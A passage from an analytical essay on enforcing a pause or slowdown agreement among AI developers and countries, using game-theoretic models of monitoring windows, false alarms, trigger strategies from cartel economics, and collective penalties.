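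Pachocki himself says that scores are hard to compare across laboratories, because developers train on different data and test on different text. A score that measures average loss per token also depends on how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200 longer ones, the first scores 0.80 and the second 1.00. A rule against scores below 0.9 would treat the first model as a breach and allow the second.

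A designer could remove this difference by measuring the loss per character. A neutral body could also keep a secret test text and score every model on it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI currently tests on a snapshot of its own code, and no comparable figures are available from other laboratories, which usually treat such measurements as trade secrets. Even with a common text, a developer whose training data happened to resemble it would get a better score without having a more capable model.

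Leaving out post-training is more serious. A limit that allowed GPT-4 would probably have allowed GPT-5.2 as well. Pachocki also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Near that score, a small improvement could correspond to a large gain in capability, so a measurement error that hardly matters now might later determine whether a developer has crossed the limit.

Perplexity therefore seems better suited to deciding when a limit needs to change than to deciding who has broken it. A designer could define a breach as an act that inspectors can confirm or rule out, such as starting a run above a compute limit without declaring it. Evaluators could then use perplexity, capability tests and post-training records to judge whether the limit still covers the models that worry people. This would reduce disputes about whether a breach had occurred, but developers would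 have to agree in advance on how to revise the limit.

### How the response window shrinks during a pause

Even a reliable alarm has to arrive within the response window. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how long this window must be for two countries to agree voluntarily to pause AI development. The leader starts six months ahead. If it stops while the follower secretly continues, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. Each country's payoff, before the cost of monitoring, depends on what both do:

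| | The other keeps the pause | The other advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps the pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The payoff of 3.2 assumes that the other country doesn't respond in time. Gan derives all four numbers from assumed values for survival, control of advanced AI, development costs and the risk of catastrophe. Like the five developers, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma.

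Suppose that monitoring detects a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the response window is w months. The chance of no finding within the window is e^(−mw). A country that advances gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time. If the other country does find out, it resumes development, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. A secret advance does not pay if

1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5,

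which simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.0319. This gives only a 32% chance of detection within the window, but that is enough because an advance brings a gain of 0.7 if it succeeds and a loss of 1.5 if it fails.

Each country also has to be willing to pay for the monitoring, which costs it 27m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, deterrence requires a window of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the pause is worth.

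The window shrinks because computing power keeps growing while the models stand still. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later in the pause has more computing power to cover the same distance:

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
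| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

The catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, though the visible gap between the countries' models is the same as on the first day. After that, the countries could still deter a breach, but deterring one would leave them with less than the 1.0 they get from racing.

Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the critical window to 3.45 months and sustains the pause through month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up, so Gan's calculation no longer applies. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.79 months, which is longer than the follower's catch-up time even on the first day, so the countries never agree to a pause. The time the leader takes to respond also comes out of the window. If the leader needs one month to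 restart after a finding, support for the pause ends at month 14.8. If it needs two months, support ends at month 10.9.

Deterrence in this model also doesn't guarantee that a breach will fail. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that breached anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10% with a 12-month window, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

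### When resuming the race is a credible response

All of this assumes that a country will resume development when it learns of a breach, which it will do only if racing is better than waiting. With Gan's payoffs, racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. Restarting recovers 1.2 in strategic value, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, but adds 0.8 in spending and danger.

If a race is dangerous enough, the threat to restart is not credible. Gan repeats the calculation for a scenario where racing from the start carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower advance than race too, so no amount of monitoring deters a breach. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, the pause is sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario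 with a 28% risk, the threat is credible immediately, but the pause is worth so much less that it is sustainable only until month 0.1.

With five developers, credibility is more complicated. If A breaches, B earns 6 more by resuming development than by waiting, whatever C, D and E do, so B's threat to resume is credible. But each of the four earns only 4 if they all resume and 7 if they all wait, so they might agree to tolerate A's breach.

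### What carries over to companies

The numbers in Gan's model are illustrative. No evidence guides the values it assigns to survival and control, so month 18.9 follows from the chosen inputs and is not a forecast. The model also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once the other overtakes its paused models. In Gan's own simulation, though, a leader that waited out the whole pause would fall behind for a time but still reach the most advanced AI first. If only the final result mattered, the follower's secret advance would give it no decisive advantage.

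The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than the date, because it requires only that usable compute grows while capability stands still. The window could shrink for companies too, and they would probably have less time than Gan's countries, because the leading US developers are closely matched and Gan finds that such rivals have shorter windows. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. These rivals cannot begin a pause at the original monitoring cost, but they can at half that cost. If the rivals are level, the window depends on how large a lead a secret run must gain to be decisive. A pause is impossible if a six-month lead is decisive, but it can last until month 12.4 if the lead must be 12 months.

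Companies may also have some advantages. A single team of evaluators could report to all the other developers, which might make monitoring cheaper than it is between two hostile states. The parties could also agree to match and verify each other's safety research. In Gan's model, such an agreement makes the pause more valuable and extends support for it to month 25.5.

Short pauses are easier to sustain because a breach does no lasting harm if the other developers are due to resume before it could succeed. Anthropic's six-week delay is well within every window in Gan's main example. But repeatedly extending a pause at the same level of capability does not restore the original window, because compute keeps accumulating.

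### The case against full transparency

Monitoring can make an agreement possible, but information about rivals can also intensify a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that can develop AI faster by neglecting safety, and find that danger increases as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A developer that discovers a close rival has a stronger reason to neglect safety than one that believes it is well ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also study how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects the risk of a race.

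This concern applies to knowing how advanced a rival is, but enforcement requires knowing whether the rival is keeping the agreement. Inspectors could therefore tell the other developers only whether a company has crossed the limit, and keep its exact position confidential. Published perplexity scores would reveal that position. OpenAI acknowledged that its figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, and said it published them because shared safety measures were urgent.

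Inspection can expose other secrets too. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the openness needed to verify an arms agreement can itself threaten a country's security. CNA reports that AI companies similarly fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring consumes, not the loss of secrets. If that loss raised the cost of monitoring from 27 to more than 47, Gan's two countries would never begin the pause.

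Reporting only whether a developer complied would reduce this exposure, but the other developers would have to trust the inspectors without seeing their evidence. Anthropic's terms for METR suggest a compromise, in which METR can withhold technical details but explain publicly what kind of information is missing. Methods that prove compliance without revealing the underlying data would require less trust, but most are not ready.

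### Signal rates for the five-developer example

Gan assumes that every finding is true. The five developers will have to act on less reliable signals. Suppose that an alarm sounds in 5% of quarters when everyone has complied, and in 30% of quarters when somebody is in breach. With evaluators inside all five companies, detection rises to 60% and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. Like the payoffs, these rates are invented. They are also optimistic compared with Gan's model, in which the highest detection probability that either country will pay for is about 15% a quarter.

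If detection in one quarter doesn't affect detection in the next, the chance that a continuing breach has raised no alarm falls as follows:

| Quarters since the breach began | Without embedded evaluators | With embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 3 | 34% | 6% |
| 4 | 24% | 3% |

If a secret run needs two quarters to produce a lasting lead, the other developers would receive an alarm before then in 51% of cases without embedded evaluators and 84% with them. They would also need time to act on it, so an alarm at the end of the second quarter might be too late.

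False alarms would occur once every 20 compliant quarters on average. The developers could reduce them by requiring a second, independent signal before acting. If that signal also had a 5% false-alarm rate and a 30% detection rate, requiring both would reduce false alarms to 0.25% and detection to 9%. Acting on either signal would raise detection to 51% but nearly double false alarms, to 9.75%.

An alarm may also be more likely to be false than true. If a developer is in breach in one quarter out of 20, a true alarm occurs in 1.5% of all quarters (0.05 × 0.30) and a false one in 4.75% (0.95 × 0.05), so only 24% of alarms are true. Embedded evaluators would raise that share to 39%, but most alarms would still be false. That matters a great deal if each one sends all five developers back to racing.

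## Punishing the whole group by returning to the race

False alarms occur in one of every 20 quarters when all five developers comply. If the developers responded to every alarm by returning to the race permanently, their agreement would last about five years on average, even if nobody ever breached it. They could instead race for a fixed number of quarters and then go back to the agreement. They would have to race for long enough to deter a breach, but each extra quarter would increase the harm from a false alarm.

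Economists first worked out this problem for cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that sell an identical product and agree to restrict their output. Each firm knows its own output but not the others'. They all see the market price, but a low price can mean either that somebody secretly produced too much or that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, for a fixed time they all produce as much as they would without an agreement, and then they restrict output again.

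A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but raises the chance of a price war, in which everyone's profits are low. If the firms choose the trigger and the length of the war well, the expected loss cancels the gain and nobody cheats. Every price war then follows a spell of weak demand, and the firms know this because none of their rivals had a reason to overproduce. They still fight the war, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices, and because no firm gains by holding back alone once the others have raised their output.

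The same holds for alarms about AI training. If a rule deters every breach, every alarm is false, but the developers still have to return to the race when one occurs.

### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, looked for this pattern in the Joint Executive Committee, a railroad cartel that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast between 1880 and 1886, when cartels were legal in the United States. The railroads hired a consultant, Albert Fink, to run the cartel. According to a lecture by Ellison, in *Dynamic Competition*, Fink paid people to count the railcars leaving Chicago, so the members knew how much each railroad carried. But they could not see whether a rival was giving its customers secret discounts.

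Porter used 328 weeks of prices and shipments to test whether the railroads had priced the same way throughout or had switched between cooperation and price wars. To separate the railroads' conduct from changes in demand, he used the freezing of the Great Lakes, which closed the cheaper shipping route every winter. He rejected the hypothesis that the railroads had priced the same way throughout. The average rate was about 28 cents per hundred pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars, and one war began when the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in a single week.

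Estimates of how often the railroads were in a price war depend on the method. Ellison's estimate is about 28% of weeks. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) repeats Porter's analysis with additional data and reports 25% by Porter's statistical estimate and 38% by press reports of the time. Green and Porter give a numerical example, close to Porter's results, in which a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

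It is less clear that the price wars deterred cheating. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, tested what set them off and found only "some support" for Green and Porter's theory. A war was more likely after one railroad had carried an unusually large share of the grain, but the effect was weak. In Ellison's account, a railroad that cheated could gain about 10% in market share while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points, so cheating would have been profitable. He also found signs that some railroads gave secret discounts. Fink may have been too slow to start price wars, or he may have used a better indicator that Ellison did not find. The data include only 8 to 11 wars, too few to settle the matter statistically.

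Mariuzzo and Walsh find that unexpected changes in the New York grain price set off the price wars, and that unusual movements in the railroads' market shares did not. This fits Green and Porter's model, in which outside shocks cause price wars among firms that have kept to their agreement. *The JEC Revisited* considers the cartel at best a partial success and instead blames its repeated breakdowns on heavy debt, noting that a cartel of express companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period.

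The railroads are therefore good evidence that rivals can fall back into open competition and return to an agreement several times without any authority forcing them to, but much weaker evidence that the threat of open competition deterred cheating.

### How long the developers would have to race

For the five developers, the necessary length of a race follows from the payoffs and the signal rates. Let f be the chance of a false alarm in a quarter when everyone complies, d the chance of an alarm when somebody breaches, and T the number of quarters the developers race after an alarm. Let V be the value of the agreement to one developer at the start of a compliant quarter, and R the value at the start of a race. Then

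V = 10 + δ[(1 − f)V + fR]

R = 4(1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ) + δᵀV.

A developer that breaches for one quarter gets 16 + δ[(1 − d)V + dR]. Compliance pays at least as well if

δ(d − f)(V − R) ≥ 6.

The left side is the extra chance of a race that a breach creates, multiplied by what a race costs. Racing for ever is worth 4/(1 − δ), and subtracting this from V gives

V − 4/(1 − δ) = 6/[1 − δ + fδ(1 − δᵀ)].

The cost of a race, V − R, is this surplus multiplied by 1 − δᵀ. Putting it into the compliance condition and simplifying leaves

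δ(1 − δᵀ) ≥ (1 − δ)/(d − 2f).

With a discount factor of 0.9, 5% false alarms and 30% detection, the right side is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The left side is 0.47 with seven quarters of racing and 0.51 with eight, so the developers would have to race for two years after every alarm. The agreement would then be worth about 87.8 units to each developer instead of 100. Even if nobody breached, the developers would spend about 29% of their time racing, because each 8 quarters of racing would follow an average of 20 compliant quarters, including the one with the alarm.

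Better detection helps a great deal. With embedded evaluators and 60% detection, returning to the race for 3 quarters is enough. The value rises to about 93.5, and the share of time spent racing falls to 13%.

Patience matters as much as detection. Even if the developers raced permanently, the left side of the condition could never exceed δ. At a discount factor of 0.8 and 30% detection, the right side is 0.2/0.2, or 1, so no race is long enough. Permanent reversion works only if

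δ ≥ 1/(1 + d − 2f),

which is 0.83 without embedded evaluators and 0.67 with them. If everyone always saw a breach and there were no false alarms, the threshold would be 1/2, as in the original calculation. A 30% chance each quarter that someone wins the race outright lowered the discount factor to about 0.69. At that level, the agreement survives only with embedded evaluators, and each alarm has to bring 7 quarters of racing.

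The term d − 2f also means that reversion can work only if a breach more than doubles the chance of an alarm. The factor is two only because a breach happens to gain a developer 6 units, the same amount that the agreement adds to its quarterly payoff. If a breach gained more, it would have to raise the chance of an alarm by a larger factor.

Because of this limit, combining signals from several monitors can make reversion fail. Suppose that each of five monitors watches one developer, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 30% detection rate, and that an alarm from any of them sends everyone back to racing. If no one breaches, the chance of an alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If A breaches, it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.95⁴, or 43.0%, which is less than twice as high, so reversion fails at any discount factor. Reversion would work if each of the five monitors independently watched all the developers, because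 detection would rise to 83.2%, but the developers would spend almost half their time racing.

The table compares these arrangements at a discount factor of 0.9. It also includes the second independent signal considered earlier, which had the same error rates as the first.

| What sets off a race | False alarms | Detection | Quarters of racing needed | Value to each developer | Time spent racing |
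|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, with embedded evaluators | 5% | 60% | 3 | 93.5 | 13% |
| One signal, without them | 5% | 30% | 8 | 87.8 | 29% |
| Either of two signals | 9.75% | 51% | 5 | 84.1 | 33% |
| Any of five monitors, each watching everyone | 22.6% | 83.2% | 4 | 75.3 | 48% |
| Both of two signals | 0.25% | 9% | No length is enough | – | – |
| Any of five monitors, each watching one developer | 22.6% | 43.0% | No length is enough | – | – |

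Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but it makes detection so unlikely that even the threat of a permanent race is too weak to deter violations.

A designer can also reduce the temptation to breach by demanding slightly less restraint. Green and Porter note that the most profitable cartel restrains output slightly less than a monopoly would, because it then needs fewer and shorter price wars. Suppose a looser limit on training reduced each developer's quarterly payoff under the agreement from 10 to 9.8, and the gain from a breach from 6 to 4. With 30% detection, the developers would need 5 quarters of racing instead of 8, and the agreement would be worth 89.0 instead of 87.8. A slightly looser agreement may therefore be worth more if the last bit of restraint adds little safety but makes a breach much more tempting.

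### Why a common penalty wastes value

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) explains why this waste is hard to avoid. In the team Holmström studied, members choose privately how hard to work, and everyone sees only what the team produces together. He proved that no way of dividing the whole output among the members will make them all work as hard as would be best for the team, because each member bears the full burden of any extra effort but receives only a share of what it adds. The team can solve the problem by agreeing that all members lose their pay if output falls short of a target, but the forfeited pay has to leave the team.

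The developers are in a similar position when an alarm doesn't show who breached. To deter a gain of 6 with 30% detection and 5% false alarms, each alarm has to cost every developer 6/(0.9 × 0.25), or about 26.7 units, which is 133 units for the group. If the developers paid this into a common pot and divided it equally, each would get its payment back and there would be no penalty. So they must either destroy the value, as they do by racing, or give it to someone outside the group. Either way, false alarms cost each developer 12 units over the life of the agreement, so no common penalty based on this alarm can make the agreement worth more than 88.

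Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) show in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* that players can avoid this loss when public signals respond differently to breaches by different players. The players can then lower the suspect's future payoffs and raise everyone else's without reducing the total. If they are patient enough, they can come as close as they like to full cooperation, even with noisy signals. Green and Porter's firms cannot do this because the market price depends only on total output, so overproduction by one firm looks exactly like overproduction by another. They also cannot punish one firm separately when they all sell the same product at the same price.

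The five monitors that made reversion impossible are good enough to support transfers. Suppose A transfers 26.7 units to the others, or about 6.7 to each, when its monitor raises an alarm. A breach raises A's chance of paying from 5% to 30%, which is just enough to deter it. If everyone complies, A pays an average of 1.33 units a quarter for its own false alarms and receives 1.33 for everyone else's, so the agreement keeps its full value of 100. A would also rather pay than leave, because staying in the agreement is worth 60 units more to it than a permanent race.

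A could make the transfer in compute instead of money, by accepting a lower limit for several quarters while the others carry on as before. Transfers can also work when the evidence doesn't identify a single suspect. If inspectors find an undeclared run at a data centre that A and B share, both can compensate C, D and E. But transfers give rivals a reason to welcome an alarm against A, or even to cause one, so the monitors have to be independent of the companies that would receive the transfer. A penalty on the whole group avoids this problem because no company gains from it.

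Identifying the breacher therefore matters more than the detection rate alone may suggest. Five monitors that each watch one company can support a rule that moves value from one developer to the rest, but they are useless for a rule that punishes everyone, even if that rule requires alarms from two of them.

### Whether to wait for more evidence

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows that the timing of information also affects how much value punishment destroys. One result compares signals that suggest a breach with signals that suggest compliance.

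Suppose evaluators issue clean certificates at irregular times, and developers receive at least one in 95% of compliant quarters but only 70% of quarters with a breach. Over a full quarter, a missing certificate is exactly as informative as an alarm, since each occurs 5% of the time under compliance and 30% of the time under a breach. If the developers check every week instead, they will find no certificate in 79% of compliant weeks and 91% of weeks with a breach. If they raced whenever a certificate was missing, they would race most of the time, and a breach would hardly change that. An alarm remains informative over a week, because its probability is about 0.4% under compliance and 2.7% under a breach. Developers can therefore respond quickly to alarms, but they should wait longer before treating a missing certificate as evidence of a breach.

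Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce also find that very patient partners can benefit from learning their results late. Suppose evaluators report every second quarter, and the developers race only if both quarters had an alarm. The threat of a single race then deters breaches in both quarters, and two false alarms in a row are rare. At a discount factor of 0.99, where perfect compliance is worth 1,000 units, this cuts the loss from false alarms from about 120 units to 60.

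But the loss from a race has to be far larger to deter a breach, because a breach in the first quarter raises the chance of a race only from 0.25% to 1.5%. At a discount factor of 0.9, deterrence would require a loss of 593 units, and even a permanent race causes a loss of less than 60. Waiting also uses up the response window. Delayed reports are therefore a poor choice for AI developers unless the developers are much more patient than the example assumes and a secret run takes a long time to produce a lead.

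People do tend to wait in laboratory experiments. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) had subjects play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under one of three conditions. Subjects saw either exactly what the other player had done, a noisy signal that both players could see, or a noisy private signal. Single-round payoffs were the same in every condition, so differences in behaviour came from the information.

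The subjects sustained cooperation in all three conditions. When signals were noisy, they used more complex strategies and were slower to punish, which reduced the harm from the noise. According to the 2015 version of *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, subjects with private signals were less forgiving than those who saw the same signal as the other player. This supports announcing alarms to all the developers together instead of letting each company rely on its own intelligence.

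The experiment is encouraging about false alarms but less so about deterrence. If the five developers waited for alarms in two consecutive quarters before returning to the race, a breach after a quiet quarter would add only 1.25 percentage points to the chance of a race, far too little to deter the breach in the example. The subjects may have cooperated for reasons the calculation leaves out, such as a wish to be fair. Companies with billions of dollars at stake may not share those reasons.

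### When the penalty is the danger

A price war harms the members of a cartel and benefits their customers. The farmers and merchants who shipped grain from Chicago paid little more than half the usual rate during the railroads' wars. But when AI developers return to the race, they create the danger the agreement was meant to prevent, and people outside the agreement bear much of the risk.

The example already includes some of this danger, since 1 of the 3 units that a breach costs each rival is accident risk. A breach lasting one quarter therefore imposes 4 units of accident risk across the four rivals. When all five developers race, each suffers 4 units of risk from the others, or 20 units in total per quarter. Eight quarters of racing add up to 160 units before discounting, 40 times the accident risk from the original breach. This total excludes harm to the public.

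Suppose that each quarter of racing also has a 1% chance of a catastrophe that ends everyone's earnings. This makes the threat of a race somewhat stronger, so 7 quarters of racing, rather than 8, are enough to deter a breach. But over ten years, races triggered by false alarms alone would create roughly a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, compared with one in three if the developers raced throughout. The agreement would remove most of the risk, and the rest would come entirely from its enforcement rule.

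A race also has effects that last after it ends. The railroads could restore the old rate after a price war and continue as before. But the five developers would resume their agreement with much more capable models after two years of unrestricted development, and safety research might be further behind than when the race began. If the agreement were meant to halve the pace of development, racing 29% of the time would raise the average pace to 64% of the racing speed.

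The danger of a race may also make the threat to return to it hard to believe. In Green and Porter's model, firms carry out the punishment because each does best by raising its output once the others do. The five developers in the example have a similar incentive to race once the others do, but in Gan's model a sufficiently dangerous race removes that incentive. They would also know that nobody had breached the agreement, and a government would find it hard to justify letting them endanger the public because of a false alarm. The developers might renegotiate and call off the punishment, a problem that affects milder penalties too.

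### Using a milder common penalty

The developers could respond to an alarm with something less dangerous than a race. They could all suspend new releases, accept closer inspection at their own expense, pay for joint safety research or forfeit part of a deposit. If each developer loses 26.7 units, the penalty deters a breach as well as 8 quarters of racing do. The developers would be little better off, since each would still lose about 12 units to false alarms, but the public would no longer face a race because of a faulty signal. Money spent on safety research might make up for some of the loss.

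A penalty that is milder for the developers needs better monitoring and must last longer to deter a breach. Suppose each developer earns 7 units a quarter during the penalty instead of the 4 it would earn in a race. With 30% detection, even making this penalty permanent would not deter a breach. With embedded evaluators, 7 quarters would be enough, compared with 3 quarters of racing, and the agreement with the milder penalty would be worth about 94.3.

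If a penalty is mild, imposing it more often is usually a bad way to compensate. In a 1992 passage reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), the economist David Pearce argues that this generally loses efficiency, because the wider set of signals that triggers the penalty is worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad. The table shows the same effect, with the agreement worth 84.1 when developers race for 5 quarters after either of two signals, but 87.8 when they race for 8 quarters after one particular signal.

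Pearce's argument favours a severe penalty that the developers rarely use. If they acted only when both signals indicated a breach, false alarms would occur in one quarter out of 400, and a penalty of 76 units would deter a breach while leaving the agreement worth 98.3. The developers would lose less than 60 units in a permanent race, so the penalty would have to be harsher than a permanent race. In an ordinary cartel, the members themselves bear such a severe penalty. For AI developers, it would make sense only if it did not endanger anyone else, which again favours a large financial loss over a race.

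A milder penalty is harder to enforce than a race. Nobody has to make a developer race when its rivals are racing, but a developer that is supposed to suspend its releases could gain by continuing. The penalty should therefore be something everyone can check. If C releases a model during a suspension, the others will know the same day, with little risk of a false alarm. According to the formula, only 2 quarters of racing are needed to deter a gain of 6 when everyone always sees a breach. The developers could reserve that threat for a member that openly refuses the milder penalty, so a faulty signal about a hidden training run would no longer start a race on its own.

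## Penalties from outside that make members police each other

The developers could suspend themselves or make themselves forfeit deposits. An outside party such as a regulator could also penalise all five whenever an alarm sounds. Unlike reversion, this would not restart the race, and it might give each developer a reason to stop its rivals from breaching the agreement.

Suppose a regulator fines every developer 12 units in any quarter with an alarm. Without embedded evaluators, a breach by A raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 30%, so it raises each developer's expected fine by 0.25 × 12 = 3 units. A gains 6 from the breach, so it is still 3 better off. The other four together pay an expected 12 units more in fines, on top of the 12 they already lose from the breach.

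Suppose the four could stop A at a total cost of 8 units, perhaps by investigating it and threatening to end their partnerships with it. If they split the cost equally, each pays 2 and avoids 3 in expected fines alone. But no developer would pay all 8 by itself, because it would avoid a loss of only 6, including the direct harm.

The fine makes policing easier to organise. Stopping A costs 8 units in total. Without the fine, stopping A saves each rival 3 units, so at least three rivals have to share the cost. With the fine, it saves each rival 6, so two are enough, paying 4 each. If the fine were above 20, a single rival would be willing to pay the whole 8, and if it were above 24, the fine alone would deter A.

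A larger fine also makes false alarms more expensive. With a fine of 12 units, false alarms cost each developer 0.6 units a quarter even if nobody breaches. At a discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to 6 units over the life of the agreement, half what false alarms would cost with a fine of 24. However, the developers lose this saving if they each spend more than 0.6 units a quarter on policing. The smaller fine is therefore better only if the threat of policing is usually enough to stop A from trying.

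### How members can respond

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn developed the theory of such penalties in a series of papers from 1988 to 1991. As Oliver (1993) explains in a review of models of collective action, the members of a penalised group may respond by forcing each other to comply, but they may also force each other to rebel. Each member therefore decides both how to behave and how to use its influence over the others:

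| | Leaves the others alone | Presses the others to comply | Presses the others to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complies** | Lets others do the policing | Cooperates fully | Stays out of trouble but supports a revolt |
| **Breaches** | Ignores the penalty | Practises "hypocritical cooperation" | Revolts openly |

Ignoring the penalty makes sense for a member if the fine is small and the other members can do little about a breach. A member that expects the others to police effectively does best to comply and leave the policing to them. Full cooperation, which means both complying and helping to police, makes sense for a member whose contribution is needed to keep the policing going.

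Hypocritical cooperation means breaching the rule while making others keep it. It can be rational because controlling someone else may require giving up less than controlling oneself. In the example, a developer gives up 6 units by complying but only 2 as its share of stopping a rival. If every additional breach added 3 units to everyone's expected fines, either action would save the developer 3 units, so policing would leave it better off than complying.

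If enough members act this way, each comes under pressure from all the others, and the whole group may end up complying. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, finds that cooperation in policing holds up surprisingly well compared with cooperation in following the rule, and suggests that hypocrisy may be crucial in getting collective action started. A developer that calls for strict enforcement while racing ahead might therefore still help create an effective system. But according to Oliver, many of Heckathorn's simulated groups never get past this stage, and some members go on complying while others bear the burden of policing.

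The reason for hypocrisy is weaker in the example. An alarm is no more likely with four breaches than with one, so a developer already in breach saves nothing in fines by stopping another developer's breach. It does avoid 3 units of direct harm, which is still more than its 2-unit share of the cost.

Resistance makes sense if members lose less by defeating the penalty together than by complying. In Heckathorn's models, members would all rather break the rule, and breaking it doesn't harm the others. The five developers differ because each earns 9.4 units a quarter when they all comply and pay for false alarms, but only 4 in a race without fines. They would have little reason to revolt against a rule that protects them from each other, though they might resist one that goes further than they want.

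Heckathorn found that compliance is more stable when the outside penalty is strong, policing takes little effort and members have a lot of influence over one another, and that very small groups work best. When Oliver reanalysed his equations, she found that the best group size increases as the risk of getting caught falls, especially below 10%. Five developers may therefore be a good number if detection is fairly reliable, but too few if it is very poor. She also notes that the 1990 model yields few general results and relies mostly on numerical examples, so it is more useful for showing which responses are possible than for predicting which one will occur.

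### Whether rival developers could police each other

The legal scholar Daryl Levinson gave the usual justification for collective sanctions in a 2003 article, which *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021) quotes. He argued that an authority may punish members because they are "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals". For this to work, members must be able to find and restrain a wrongdoer more easily than the authority could.

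People in close-knit communities often can. Nakao and Chai (2011), in *Criminal conflict as collective punishment*, consider three reasons why a victim's relatives might take revenge on an offender's whole community:

- They don't know which member committed the offence.
- The offender cares about the people who will suffer.
- The community will start to discipline its own members.

They find the most historical support for the last explanation. In medieval Iceland, for example, fear of a feud led neighbours to drive out people who might start one. The neighbours knew who the troublemakers were, and could shun them or refuse to do business with them.

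Rival AI developers know much less about each other than neighbours do, and they have fewer ways to put pressure on each other. Their engineers may be better than a regulator's staff at judging what kind of training a new model required, but a developer most wants to hide its work from its competitors. A designer also can't rely on developers' concern for each other, since a developer may not mind if its rivals pay a fine.

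The example shows how much this ignorance matters. Suppose the four rivals each spend 2 units on policing but don't always stop a breach. Without the fine, stopping a breach saves each of them 3 units, so policing is worthwhile only if it works at least two-thirds of the time. The fine raises the saving to 6 units, so policing needs to work only one-third of the time. That helps developers with a reasonable chance of discovering a breach, but not those with almost none.

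Embedded evaluators may reverse the advantage that Levinson describes, because they can see inside a company while its rivals can't. If the evaluators detect 60% of breaches, with a 5% false alarm rate at each company, the regulator can deter A by fining A alone about 10.9 units. Fining the other four companies would then add nothing. A collective penalty is most useful when outsiders can tell that an undeclared run took place but only the developers can find out whose it was, for instance at a shared data centre.

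### Who the outsider could be

The outsider does not have to be a central enforcer, but it must control something that all the developers want. There are several candidates, each with an obvious weakness:

| Outsider | Possible penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Closer inspection or a temporary limit on new models | It has no power over developers abroad |
| Insurer | Higher premiums for the whole industry | A competing insurer can offer careful developers a lower price |
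| Chip or cloud supplier | Delayed deliveries or less computing power | It loses sales by penalising its customers |
| Large customers | Suspended purchases | Each customer gains if it keeps buying while the others stop |

A collective penalty could be counterproductive if the regulator cannot penalise every member. If E breaches the agreement from another country and the regulator fines A, B, C and D, they pay for the conduct of a company they may not be able to influence, and E's lead becomes more valuable. A national regulator should therefore penalise the group only for breaches by companies it can also penalise.

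The effect of collective punishment also depends on the outsider's own interests. Chapkovski describes an unpublished 2007 experiment by Eric Dickson in which players of a public-goods game decided how much of their money to put into a fund that benefited everyone. One of the five players in each group acted as the authority and could punish the other four together. Collective punishment produced a small, short-lived increase in cooperation when the authority earned more as contributions rose, but it reduced cooperation when the authority's interests conflicted with the group's. A chip supplier that earns more when developers train larger models would therefore be a doubtful choice to enforce a slower pace.

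### What collective penalties achieved in the laboratory

Chapkovski's own experiment compared collective penalties with individual ones. He divided 108 Columbia University students into groups of three, which stayed together for 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a group project. Each contributed token gave each of the three players half a token, so contributing raised the group's total but left the contributor with less.

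A computer checked each group with a probability of one-third per round. If it found that a player had contributed fewer than 11 tokens, it deducted 7 tokens, either from that player alone or from all three members. In half the treatments, players could also punish each other after the check, by paying 1 token to take 2 from another player. The average contributions were:

| | Players could not punish each other | Players could punish each other |
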